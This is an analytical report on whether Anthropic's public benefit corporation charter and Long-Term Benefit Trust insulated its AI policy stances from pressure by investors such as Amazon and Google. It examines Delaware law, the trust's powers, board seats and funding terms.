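# Whether Anthropic's governance insulated its policy stances from investor pressure

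## The question and how it can be tested

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of artificial intelligence models that people use as a chatbot and for writing software. Seven people who had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop the technology safely. One of them, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), it raised more than $107 billion from the initial public offering (IPO) and a private share sale alongside it, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

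Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this passage from some 94 pages of warnings. The company also campaigns for governments to regulate AI, and an investor may disagree with it about this. A law that requires safety tests can delay a product. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic, build their own AI models and would have to obey the same law. Politicians who dislike regulation can also retaliate. Anthropic warned investors of possible "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. It said this might include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government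 contracts, and that it expects to continue its advocacy.

Anthropic would lose little revenue directly if it angered the government, since federal and other agencies bring in less than 1% of the total, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The larger worry is that business customers could be scared off too.

This report tests the claim that Anthropic's governance allows it to take policy positions that its investors would rather it kept quiet about. When it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic argued that corporate law's main accountability mechanisms all push directors towards the financial interests of stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. It offered two remedies. The first is its status as a public benefit corporation, a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests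 of people affected and a stated public purpose. The second is the trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect part of the board so that directors answer to somebody besides investors.

This claim is narrower than it first sounds. Anthropic wrote of balancing the two interests, and it expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. It did not say which of these categories would include a letter about a state bill. Amodei went further on the day of the listing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." But he was talking about how fast the company trains and releases its models. The record since 2024 offers some evidence on whether the same resolve also covers its positions on legislation.

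### Insulation and levers

A stance is insulated if the company keeps it when investors who want a different one have the means to press for it, and if governance is part of the reason. The first condition is needed because a stance that nobody challenged doesn't show how well the company could have defended it. The second excludes stances the company kept because they were profitable, for which the trust deserves no credit.

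The means of pressing a company are its investors' levers. Six of them matter for Anthropic:

- A vote. Shareholders with votes elect and remove directors, and a director who expects to lose the next election may listen to them beforehand.
- A board seat. A director hears of decisions early and can argue against them in the room. When Anthropic set up the trust, it also created a seat for its newer investors to fill.
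- The next round of money. An investor can refuse to buy more shares or offer a lower price. Once a company has listed, investors can sell, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that safety decisions which hurt profits will move the share price and give investors reason to press.
- Computing supply. Anthropic has committed itself to at least $518 billion of computing over ten years, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Reuters. It cannot cancel about 80% of this, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.
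- A sales channel. The same report puts the share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue that came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google at 47%.
- Private access to the chief executive. Most shareholders cannot get him on the telephone. A few can.

The trust and the benefit corporation change who elects the directors and what the directors may lawfully consider. They don't provide Anthropic with chips or customers, and the investors who could withhold the most may have little use for a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its Class N shares, which carry a claim on profits but no general vote, as mainly strategic business partners. An investor that rents data centres to Anthropic keeps its strongest source of influence even without a vote.

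Governance can still help against such an investor, but only indirectly. Directors who need not fear dismissal by shareholders can decide to accept a late delivery or a lost sale. A supplier that has signed a long contract presumably owes the capacity, which weakens its threat to withhold it. But the buyer then needs steady revenue to pay the bill, which gives other investors and customers more leverage.

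### Four questions for each episode

The episodes run from 2024 to the listing. They include two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, on the safety duties of companies that build the largest AI models, and the federal attempts to bar states from enforcing AI laws. Next come a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude and the months before the listing. The same four questions apply to each episode.

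1. Did investors want a different stance?
2. Had they a lever?
3. Did the stance hold?
4. Was the governance the reason?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, investors did not test the stance in that episode, and the third question does not arise. The third is harder to answer because a company can publicly support a position while asking for amendments that remove its most burdensome parts, and it can also change a position because someone persuaded it. It helps to compare the company's final stance with its earlier one and to check whether any change came before or after the pressure.

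The fourth question requires knowing who controlled the board at the time. Anthropic designed the trust's power to grow in steps, from choosing a minority of directors to choosing a majority within four years, so the company's behavior can be compared across those periods. If Anthropic held to its policy stances just as firmly while the trustees' directors were a minority, the trust's majority cannot explain that firmness. The comparison is heavily confounded because Anthropic's wealth and its dependence on suppliers grew over the same years.

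### Other reasons a stance might hold

The founders may believe what they say. They left OpenAI over safety, so they might back a safety bill under any corporate charter. Their voting power strengthens this explanation. Since the listing, a single Class F share has given the seven founders together 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that they will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Founder control is a form of governance, but it protects whatever the founders want. Founders with the same share and opposite politics could use it to fight AI regulation, and investors would be equally unable to stop them. This report therefore treats founder control as an alternative to the claim that the trust and the benefit corporation insulated Anthropic's policy stances from investor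 pressure.

Cynics tend to attribute Anthropic's policy stances to commercial advantage, and some of the company's own statements lend support to that explanation. In announcing the trust, it wrote that public benefit and commercial success are often "strongly synergistic". A company that already tests its models spends little to comply with a law that requires testing, while a rival that does not must build a testing program from scratch. A reputation for safety can also help sell software to cautious customers and attract engineers. These advantages don't make the stance insincere, but an ordinary board concerned only with profit might have taken the same one.

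Investors may also have agreed with Anthropic's policy stances, or not cared about them. A fund whose stake has multiplied in value has little reason to quarrel over a California bill. But the governance may also have affected who invested. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would discount the stock because Anthropic is a benefit corporation. Those who mind most would then pay less or stay away, leaving the shareholders least likely to complain. In that case the legal form would have reduced investor pressure before any dispute began, and an observer would see only contented investors. It is hard to think of public evidence that would distinguish this from plain agreement.

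The last rival explanation is money, because a company with enough of it can let an unhappy investor go. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, 80% of everything it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. With short-term investments, the total was about $131 billion. This put Anthropic in a strong position to refuse a venture capital fund, but it looks less independent given its computing commitments of at least $518 billion, roughly four times that total. The 2026 figures also don't show whether it could have let an investor go in 2024, when it was much smaller and had most of its fundraising still to do.

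### Pressure that leaves no record

Investors seldom press a company in public. Joseph McCahery, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed 143 institutional investors, including mutual, hedge and pension funds, about how they deal with the companies they own. The most common tactic was private conversation with management, which 63% had used, according to *The Threat of Exit* from the McCombs School of Business. Only 18% had criticised management openly at a meeting, and 16% had submitted a shareholder proposal. McCahery (2015) wrote in *Corporate Governance Preferences of Institutional Investors* that outsiders know little of what investors want or ask for unless the investors choose to speak out.

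The survey is over a decade old, and it covered funds, which are a different kind of owner from a cloud company that has invested in its own customer. If anything, Anthropic's backers before the listing had more reason than those funds to talk privately. The published paper, *Behind the scenes*, reports that investors intervene more intensively when they hold for the long term and worry less about being able to sell quickly. The owner of a large stake in an unlisted company roughly fits that description.

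Two news reports from 4 March 2026 show that investors' public silence can be badly misleading, because it can hide both support and pressure in private. The Pentagon was then threatening to cut Anthropic off from its contractors. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, found that a number of the company's backers were saying nothing in public. Their silence could be mistaken for indifference or desertion, but one investor told him that Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet. Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say* cites seven unnamed people who described many private contacts, in which investors assured Anthropic of their support and also pushed for a settlement.

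The second difficulty is anticipatory restraint. A company that knows what its investors dislike can choose a mild stance from the start, so they have no reason to object. Even good sources inside the company could miss this, because there is no angry meeting to leak. The company then keeps its mild stance to the end and appears steadfast.

Of these two blind spots, anticipatory restraint makes a company look better insulated than it is, while secret pressure can make it look less insulated, because outsiders don't see when it turns down a powerful investor in private. A stance that visibly gave way soon after investors pressed is therefore better evidence than one that held, and a stance that held is better evidence if the company is known to have lost something by keeping it.

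### An invented example

Suppose that an AI company supports a state bill requiring outside safety tests before the release of a large model. A chipmaker that owns a non-voting 5% stake in the company, and will supply its next batch of chips, fears that the tests will slow the industry down and reduce orders. (Chipmakers do invest in AI companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC among the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale.) An executive at the chipmaker calls the AI company's chief executive, complains about the bill and mentions that the chips might arrive three months late.

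In an invented example, supporting the bill is worth an expected $80 million to the company after the cost of the tests, because customers trust tested models and rivals must catch up. A late delivery would cost the company $400 million. If the chief executive thinks there is a 10% chance that the chipmaker will carry out its threat, the expected loss is $40 million, and a board that cared only about profit would keep supporting the bill. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is $200 million, and the same board would drop the bill. A board that still supported it would be giving up an expected $120 million for something other than profit.

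Let *b* be the commercial gain from the stance, *p* the chance that the investor carries out the threat, *L* the loss if it does, and *m* the monetary value that the people in charge place on the mission. The company keeps the stance when *b* + *m* > *pL*. The commercial gain alone explains this when *b* > *pL*. The mission decides the outcome only when *pL* falls between *b* and *b* + *m*, and even then *m* may come from the founders' own beliefs rather than from the trust.

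Each explanation predicts a different outcome if the facts change. If commercial interest explains the stance, the company will keep it at 10% and abandon it at 50%. If the founders' convictions explain it, the company will keep it at both levels, whoever elects the board, as long as the founders stay in charge and don't change their minds. If governance explains it, the company's rules will be the reason it keeps the stance at 50%. The directors chosen by investors will want to withdraw support, and shareholders would replace the chief executive if they could, but the directors chosen by the trust will keep him. The evidence for governance would be clearer still if the chief executive wanted to give in and the trust's directors stopped him.

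If indifference is the explanation, no investor will contact the company to object to its stances. The chipmaker may lobby against the bill in its own name, but it will still ship on time. If money is the explanation, the company will defy an investor who threatens to skip the next funding round but be much more careful with the chipmaker, because cash cannot buy chips that nobody else has in stock. If it had a second supplier, it should be willing to defy the chipmaker too.

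This sorting fails if the company softens its position before anyone complains. Suppose the chief executive expects the chipmaker to call and complain, and so backs a weaker bill from the start, one that requires only a published safety plan. No one complains and the chips arrive on time, just as they would if the chipmaker did not care. An early draft of the company's position or a former employee might reveal the restraint. Without such evidence, one can compare the company's positions on different bills. If it is bold on every subject except those where its chipmaker stands to lose, concern about the chipmaker has probably influenced its positions.

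## 2021 to 2023: the benefit corporation and the trust

Anthropic became a Delaware public benefit corporation in 2021 and set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Both came before the company's first big fight over an AI bill, in 2024, so nobody could have designed them around the politics of a particular law.

### What Delaware law permits

A benefit corporation names its public purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance that purpose against stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects, but it does not set their relative weight. A board can therefore claim to have complied whether it nearly always favours profit or often favours the mission.

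Anthropic's stated benefit is broad. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked at the company's old certificates, found that the benefit in the 2021 version was advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while the wording in later versions up to 2024 was "long term benefit of humanity". Either wording can support campaigning for AI safety law or opposing a bill that the directors believe would restrict careful developers and do nothing about careless ones.

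Section 365 makes it hard to punish directors for how they strike the balance. They have met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so the founders can vote on such matters despite their large holdings. Getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director has some other conflict or the certificate provides otherwise. The company can therefore usually still spare the director from paying damages.

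The law permits the board to take a costly policy stance but does not require it to. Suppose a bill would cost the company $50 million a year in safety tests. The directors, none of whom has a personal interest, read a memo on the costs and risks and vote to support the bill because the tests might prevent a disaster. A stockholder who thinks the money wasted will almost certainly lose in court. A stockholder would also almost certainly lose if the same board had read the same memo and voted to oppose the bill.

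Even the permission may add little in practice. Delaware courts rarely second-guess the business decisions of an ordinary company's board, and such a board could back the same bill on the ground that a good reputation with regulators and customers is profitable in the long run. Benefit corporation status matters most when directors expect a stance to lose stockholders money permanently, and so can't honestly make that argument. Anthropic has claimed this freedom in its draft prospectus, which warned of decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

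### Who may sue

Members of the public cannot enforce the mission, even though it is meant to benefit them, because directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance that benefit against other interests, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake.

In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. If one treats all shares as equally valuable, 2% was then worth about $19 billion, so hardly anybody except the founders and the largest backers could have sued. In a listed company, the plaintiffs need the lesser of 2% of the shares and stock with a market value of $2 million. At the offer price of $83, this comes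 to

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

A hundred people with 241 shares each would qualify if they sued together. At the listing valuation of around $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake would have been worth $30 billion, or 15,000 times as much.

So the listing gave small shareholders a way to sue that they had lacked. One group could sue claiming that the board cared too much about the mission, and another claiming that it cared too little. Either group would still have to meet the other conditions for such suits, which generally include having owned stock when the board made the decision, and the court would then apply the lenient test in section 365. The suit would probably be more of a nuisance than a danger, but a judge who let it proceed could make the company hand over internal documents about why it backed a bill.

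The trust is also a stockholder, but its single share has no claim on profits and falls far below either threshold. The trustees therefore could not sue directors on their own over the balance they struck, and would have to replace them if the board neglected the mission. The law's remaining check is a report the board must give stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and standards itself, and it need not publish the report unless the company's own rules require it.

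### How the trust works

Anthropic said it added a trust to its benefit corporation structure because of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Unlike customers, the general public cannot bargain with the company over price and terms. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size before laws and norms caught up.

The documents for Anthropic's Series A funding round in 2021 included a first version of the trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and searched for trustees. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds and which let it elect and remove certain directors.

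*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest account of the design. The three lawyers drew up the design and write as the company's outside counsel. John Morley teaches at Yale Law School, and the other two are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a firm also listed among the counsel on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). They are well informed, but they are also presenting their client's case.

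Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Sitting trustees elect new ones, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees own no equity and take no share of profits, and the company pays them only for their time, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke joined them in 2026. They therefore gain nothing directly from a rise in the share price. But terms last only one year, so that trustees reassess each other often, and this lets them replace a colleague they find difficult within a year, after consulting the chief executive about the successor.

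The trust is legally a "purpose trust", which pursues an aim and has no beneficiaries. Its aim matches the company's own, so the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who wanted the company to campaign for an AI law regardless of the harm to its business would have trouble reconciling that with the trust's purpose.

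Under the certificate, the trust could fill one of the board's five seats at first, then two, then three, depending on time and fundraising. The third seat was due eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 if that came first. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware in June 2024. Anthropic raised the money early, and AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* dates the trust's right to a second seat to July of that year and to a third to November. Because of the fundraising trigger, raising money faster meant that people with no investment in the company could choose most of its board sooner.

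The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain actions. Anthropic must give them five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock that carries half or more of the votes, and it must notify them before it transfers a sufficiently capable AI model. These are the "extreme events" for which the company said it wanted the trust. A letter to a governor about a bill is a very different kind of action, so the trustees might well learn of it only after it becomes public. They can ask the company for information on anything reasonably relevant to their purpose, but it may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid plainly unreasonable expense.

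If the trustees disliked a policy stance, they could advise against it. Beyond that they would have to work through the board, because the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trust can remove the directors it elected and choose others, who can then instruct or replace him. This process is slow for a disagreement over one bill. The trust can protect the chief executive from investors more quickly, because they cannot vote out a Class T director who supports him against them.

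### Could shareholders overrule the trust?

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues defended this as a failsafe, since the trust was an experiment and stockholders needed a remedy if it went wrong. The required majority would rise over time as the company learned how well the trust worked and as its technology became more powerful. The trustees could also agree changes with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to appoint a majority of the board. The option of agreeing changes with the directors presumably ended then because the trustees would in effect have been negotiating with their own appointees.

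Stein-Perlman feared that the exception allowing a supermajority to abolish the trustees' powers might leave the trust powerless. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that outsiders did not know in 2024 how large the supermajority had to be or who held the votes. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it easily. Even without a vote, trustees who know that investors can abolish their powers may take care not to annoy them. This is anticipatory restraint again, but by the trustees rather than the chief executive. Stein-Perlman also counted the secrecy against Anthropic, because he thought publishing the trust agreement would do the company little harm unless the details were embarrassing.

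Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of long-standing stockholders, "enforce" the trust. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had cross-posted the piece, explained that someone must be able to hold trustees to their duties and that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to do it, but was not sure whether the power extended to dissolving the trust. Stein-Perlman later heard from an independent person that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it.

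The main dispute in the replies was over the word "powerless". One critic accepted much of the analysis but rejected the headline, arguing that legal and political limits on a power do not abolish it, just as a US president still has a veto even though Congress can override it. The critic said the trust would be powerless only if investors could trivially stop it, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. The other side pointed to OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but had to take him back within days, despite its legal right to fire him. The critic answered that the board might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances.

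Both can be right, since one describes legal authority and the other describes what happens when somebody uses it. The OpenAI case is still a fair warning. Employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft did much to weaken the board's position there. They didn't need a shareholder vote to do it, so a rule requiring 75% of the votes would not have helped.

Another commenter suggested, more charitably, that the trust might be strong and that the secrecy might be meant to keep investors from dwelling on it while OpenAI was fresh in their minds. But somebody replied that Anthropic already advertised the trust's independence and some investors' dislike of it. Large investors would presumably have read the terms before investing anyway.

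A few weeks later, the certificate showed that Anthropic needed approval from 75% of the board and from shareholders, by one of two routes, to change the provisions on the trust. Non-voting shares and the trust's own shares did not count. Investors receive "preferred" stock in funding rounds, the earliest of which was Series A.

| Shareholder route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
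| By group: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| By group: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| By group: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Or by total: all votes together | 75% | 85% |

The group route requires every group to agree, so investors could never have used it without the founders. The outcome on the other route depends on how many votes the founders and their allies held, which is not public. If they held 20%, outside investors acting unanimously would have had 80%, enough in 2024 but too little from November 2025. If they held 30%, investors would have failed in both periods. Stein-Perlman's fear about Amazon and Google is much less warranted, because their shares carry no general vote.

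A change also needed the approval of 75% of the directors, which meant four votes on a five-member board. Once the trust had chosen two of the five directors, those two could block a change together. AI Lab Watch called the absence of anything terrible in the certificate a small positive sign, and Stein-Perlman later tentatively came to see the thresholds as reasonable.

He never got to see the trust agreement, a separate contract. It was still unpublished two years later, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post of 7 October, examined the certificate that Anthropic had amended in September. The certificate contained no provision allowing other shareholders to override the trust, and converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any mechanism for dismantling the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.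 A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might have obliged the trust to choose directors in a particular way. The listing in November brought a new rule for dissolving the trust.

"Powerless" was too strong a word for the trust. Under the published terms, investors who wanted to remove it needed most of the board and either the founders or a very large shareholder majority. But this makes the trust's survival depend heavily on the founders, so it is harder to credit the trust itself, rather than the founders, with protecting a policy stance.

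### The trustees and their turnover

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a development charity; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosts effective altruist projects. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The remaining trustees had replaced neither by the time the certificate came out that summer, so the trust seems to have had three trustees instead of five when California's legislature was finishing SB 1047.

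By July 2026 only Shah remained from the original group. Two others had joined: Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January. Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, joined in October, which left one place open.

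These trustees have experience of governments and large institutions, but none is an AI safety researcher, as Christiano was. thezvi concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This may not be a disadvantage on policy stances, because a judge and a foreign policy expert are better placed than most to weigh a letter about legislation. They may also be quicker to see the merits of a compromise.

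The vacant seat was Cuéllar's. Kahn reports that he left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But the independence rules, which bar trustees from owning shares, evidently did not prevent one from joining the management that the trust exists to check. His new post is also close to the company's dealings with governments.

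### Who sat on the board, and when

The trust's right to board seats has a quite different history from its use of that right. The table covers the directors from the trust's first election to October 2026. The last column shows how many of the directors serving after each change were the trust's.

| Director | Elected by | On the board | Trust's directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | Since before 2024 | – |
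| Daniela Amodei, president | Common shareholders | Since before 2024 | – |
| Yasmin Razavi | Voting preferred shareholders | In the seat created for investors in 2023 | – |
| Jay Kreps | Trust | May 2024 to May 2026 | 1 of 4 |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | Since May 2025 | 2 of 5 |
| Chris Liddell | Trust | Since early 2026 | 3 of 6 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | Since spring 2026 | 4 of 7 |
| Vacant (formerly Kreps) | Trust to fill | Empty from May 2026, still so on 7 October | 3 of 6 |

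Kreps runs the software company Confluent. Hastings co-founded Netflix and became the lead independent director. Liddell served in Donald Trump's first White House. Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had, and the seat count confirms it. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees "now make up a majority" of a board of seven. That requires at least four appointees, and the Amodeis and Razavi held three of the seats, so Liddell must be one of the trust's appointees. The same announcement lists Kreps, who resigned in May 2026, as a director, so the majority began no later than that month.

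The trust lost its board majority when one of its directors resigned, leaving three trust directors and three others. Under the certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split along those lines over a policy stance, Dario Amodei would have decided it. The prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members, which is accurate because an empty seat is still authorised. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but had not done so by early October.

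The trust had been slow before. News reports in 2023 expected it to elect its first director that autumn, but Kreps was not announced until May 2024. From November 2024 the trust had the right to elect three of the five directors, but it had elected only Kreps before it added Hastings. Electing a third director to a board of five would apparently have required one of the Amodeis to give up a seat. The board instead grew to seven, which gave the trust its four directors and let both siblings stay.

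The later episodes fall as follows:

- In the summer of 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, the trust had one director and had just gained the right to a second.
- From May to September 2025, when Anthropic opposed the federal moratorium and endorsed SB 53, the trust had two directors of five and an unused right to a majority.
- The Pentagon dispute began in February 2026, probably before the trust's majority existed, and continued after it had lapsed.
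- In the run-up to the listing, at least until early October, the board was evenly split.

Votes by a trust-appointed majority therefore cannot explain what Anthropic did in 2024 or 2025. The trustees' unused right to appoint more directors could still have mattered, since it gave the board a reason to keep the trustees content. But that would be a reason to respect the mission in general, and it would have affected Anthropic's stance on a particular bill only if the trustees cared about that bill.

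Investors never had a majority either. In every row of the table they elected one director, Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. In 2024 the other directors were two founders and Kreps. So it was already hard for investors to take control of the board before the trust gained its majority, and the founders' two seats contributed at least as much to this as the trust's one seat.

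Razavi's seat gave her more than a vote. Earlier versions of the certificate required either her consent or that of 61% of the directors for certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement. On a full board of five, 61% means four directors, so acting without her consent required all the others to agree. Such lists usually cover money and control, and it would be unusual for one to include a position on legislation. The September 2026 certificate left the investors' director with fewer special powers, mainly a say over whether some new issues of stock trigger protections for existing holders.

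Anthropic's announcements describe the trust's influence on policy in general terms. The trustees advise the board and leadership on critical decisions, particularly on risks and effects on society, and a campaign for AI legislation could easily be one of them. The announcements of Narasimhan's and Bernanke's appointments give no instance of the trustees supporting, opposing or changing the company's position on a bill.

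## 2023 to 2026: growing dependence on Amazon, Google and sovereign funds

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, did not elect any of its directors, though other investors elected one. Their shares carry no general vote, so any influence they have over the company's policy stances must come from their money, contracts, computing power or the customers they bring. All of these grew between 2023 and the listing, but Anthropic also became better able to do without any one investor's money.

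### Who invested, and on what terms

Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It paid $1.25 billion that month and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, a merger inquiry summary from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. In return Amazon received convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares at an agreed price. In November 2024 it agreed to invest another $4 billion. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the conversion price of Amazon's and Google's notes at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the listing price of $83, the notes with the lower conversion price had multiplied in value about 40 times and the others about 16 times.

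Some of Amazon's later funding was conditional. Infobae reports that Amazon paid $5 billion in 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, which Webull describes as depending on commercial milestones. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report on the October prospectus carried by Hindustan Times, says Amazon has paid about $18 billion since 2023, with up to $15 billion still to come. Both counts total up to $33 billion once Amazon's earlier $8 billion is added to Infobae's figures, so Amazon had probably paid a further $5 billion that Infobae still lists as promised.

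Google's payments are harder to date. Infobae reports that Google invested $2 billion in 2023 and $10 billion in 2024, and promised up to $30 billion more. But in January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found only $2.55 billion in public reports. The $10 billion therefore almost certainly came later.

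| Date | Investor | Paid | Promised on conditions | Price or valuation | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | $0.55 billion | – | – | No vote; may consult management |
| September 2023 to March 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | – | Convertible notes | No vote; may consult management; early notice of a takeover |
| October 2023 | Google | $2 billion | – | Convertible notes | No vote; may consult management |
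| 2024 | Institutions buying FTX's stake | About $1.3 billion in two sales, to FTX's estate | – | Roughly 8% of Anthropic | – |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion, in stages to 2025 | – | Convertible notes | No vote |
| September 2025 | Funding round including Qatar's fund and GIC | $13 billion | – | $183 billion | No board seat for either fund |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | – | Up to $15 billion | – | No board seat |
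| 2025 or 2026 | Google | $10 billion | Up to $30 billion | – | No vote |
| February 2026 | Funding round including GIC and MGX | $30 billion | – | $380 billion | No board seat for either fund |
| From April 2026 | Amazon | About $10 billion | Up to $15 billion | – | No vote |
| May 2026 | Series H funding round | $65 billion | – | $965 billion | No new board seat |
| November 2026 | Private placement at the listing | $26 billion | – | $83 a share, about $1.5 trillion | No vote on Google's shares |

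The rows should not be added together, because the 2026 rounds may include money that the technology companies had promised earlier. Google also met part of its $30 billion promise by buying $10 billion of shares in the private placement.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, invested in Anthropic in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2022. *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, a firm that holds Anthropic shares, reports that the bankruptcy estate sold its stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024. The estate received $884 million for about two thirds of the shares in March and about $452 million for the rest later that year, or roughly $1.3 billion in all. Because none of this money went to Anthropic, the buyers could not threaten to withhold it from the company, although a few might have hoped to take part in later rounds.

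The sovereign investors are the Qatar Investment Authority; GIC, which manages much of Singapore's reserves; and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. They joined large funding rounds alongside many other funds. None of the three received a board seat.

When Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, which draws on the Financial Times and Reuters. Both companies invested again in the private placement at the listing, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, which also names AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC as buyers. Nvidia and Google each took $10 billion. Every buyer makes or designs chips or runs data centres, so they all profit when Anthropic expands.

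### What Amazon and Google received instead of votes

After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both stakes are entirely Class N stock, which Anthropic designed to turn into voting Class A stock only after a sale to an unaffiliated buyer, so neither company could gain votes from its investment while it kept the shares. Amazon could have owned 23.8% if it had converted all its notes, but it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Infobae puts that cap at 12%, presumably measured on a different basis from the 14.7%, and Google's at 14.99%.

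Both companies had negotiated rights outside the share classes. The fullest public account of Google's rights is the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), published after the regulator investigated whether the partnership counted as a merger. A side letter, first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024, gave Google a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues". The CMA redacted the examples of such issues and two further rights. It learned of the letter's terms only in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's investment, because public announcements had not included them.

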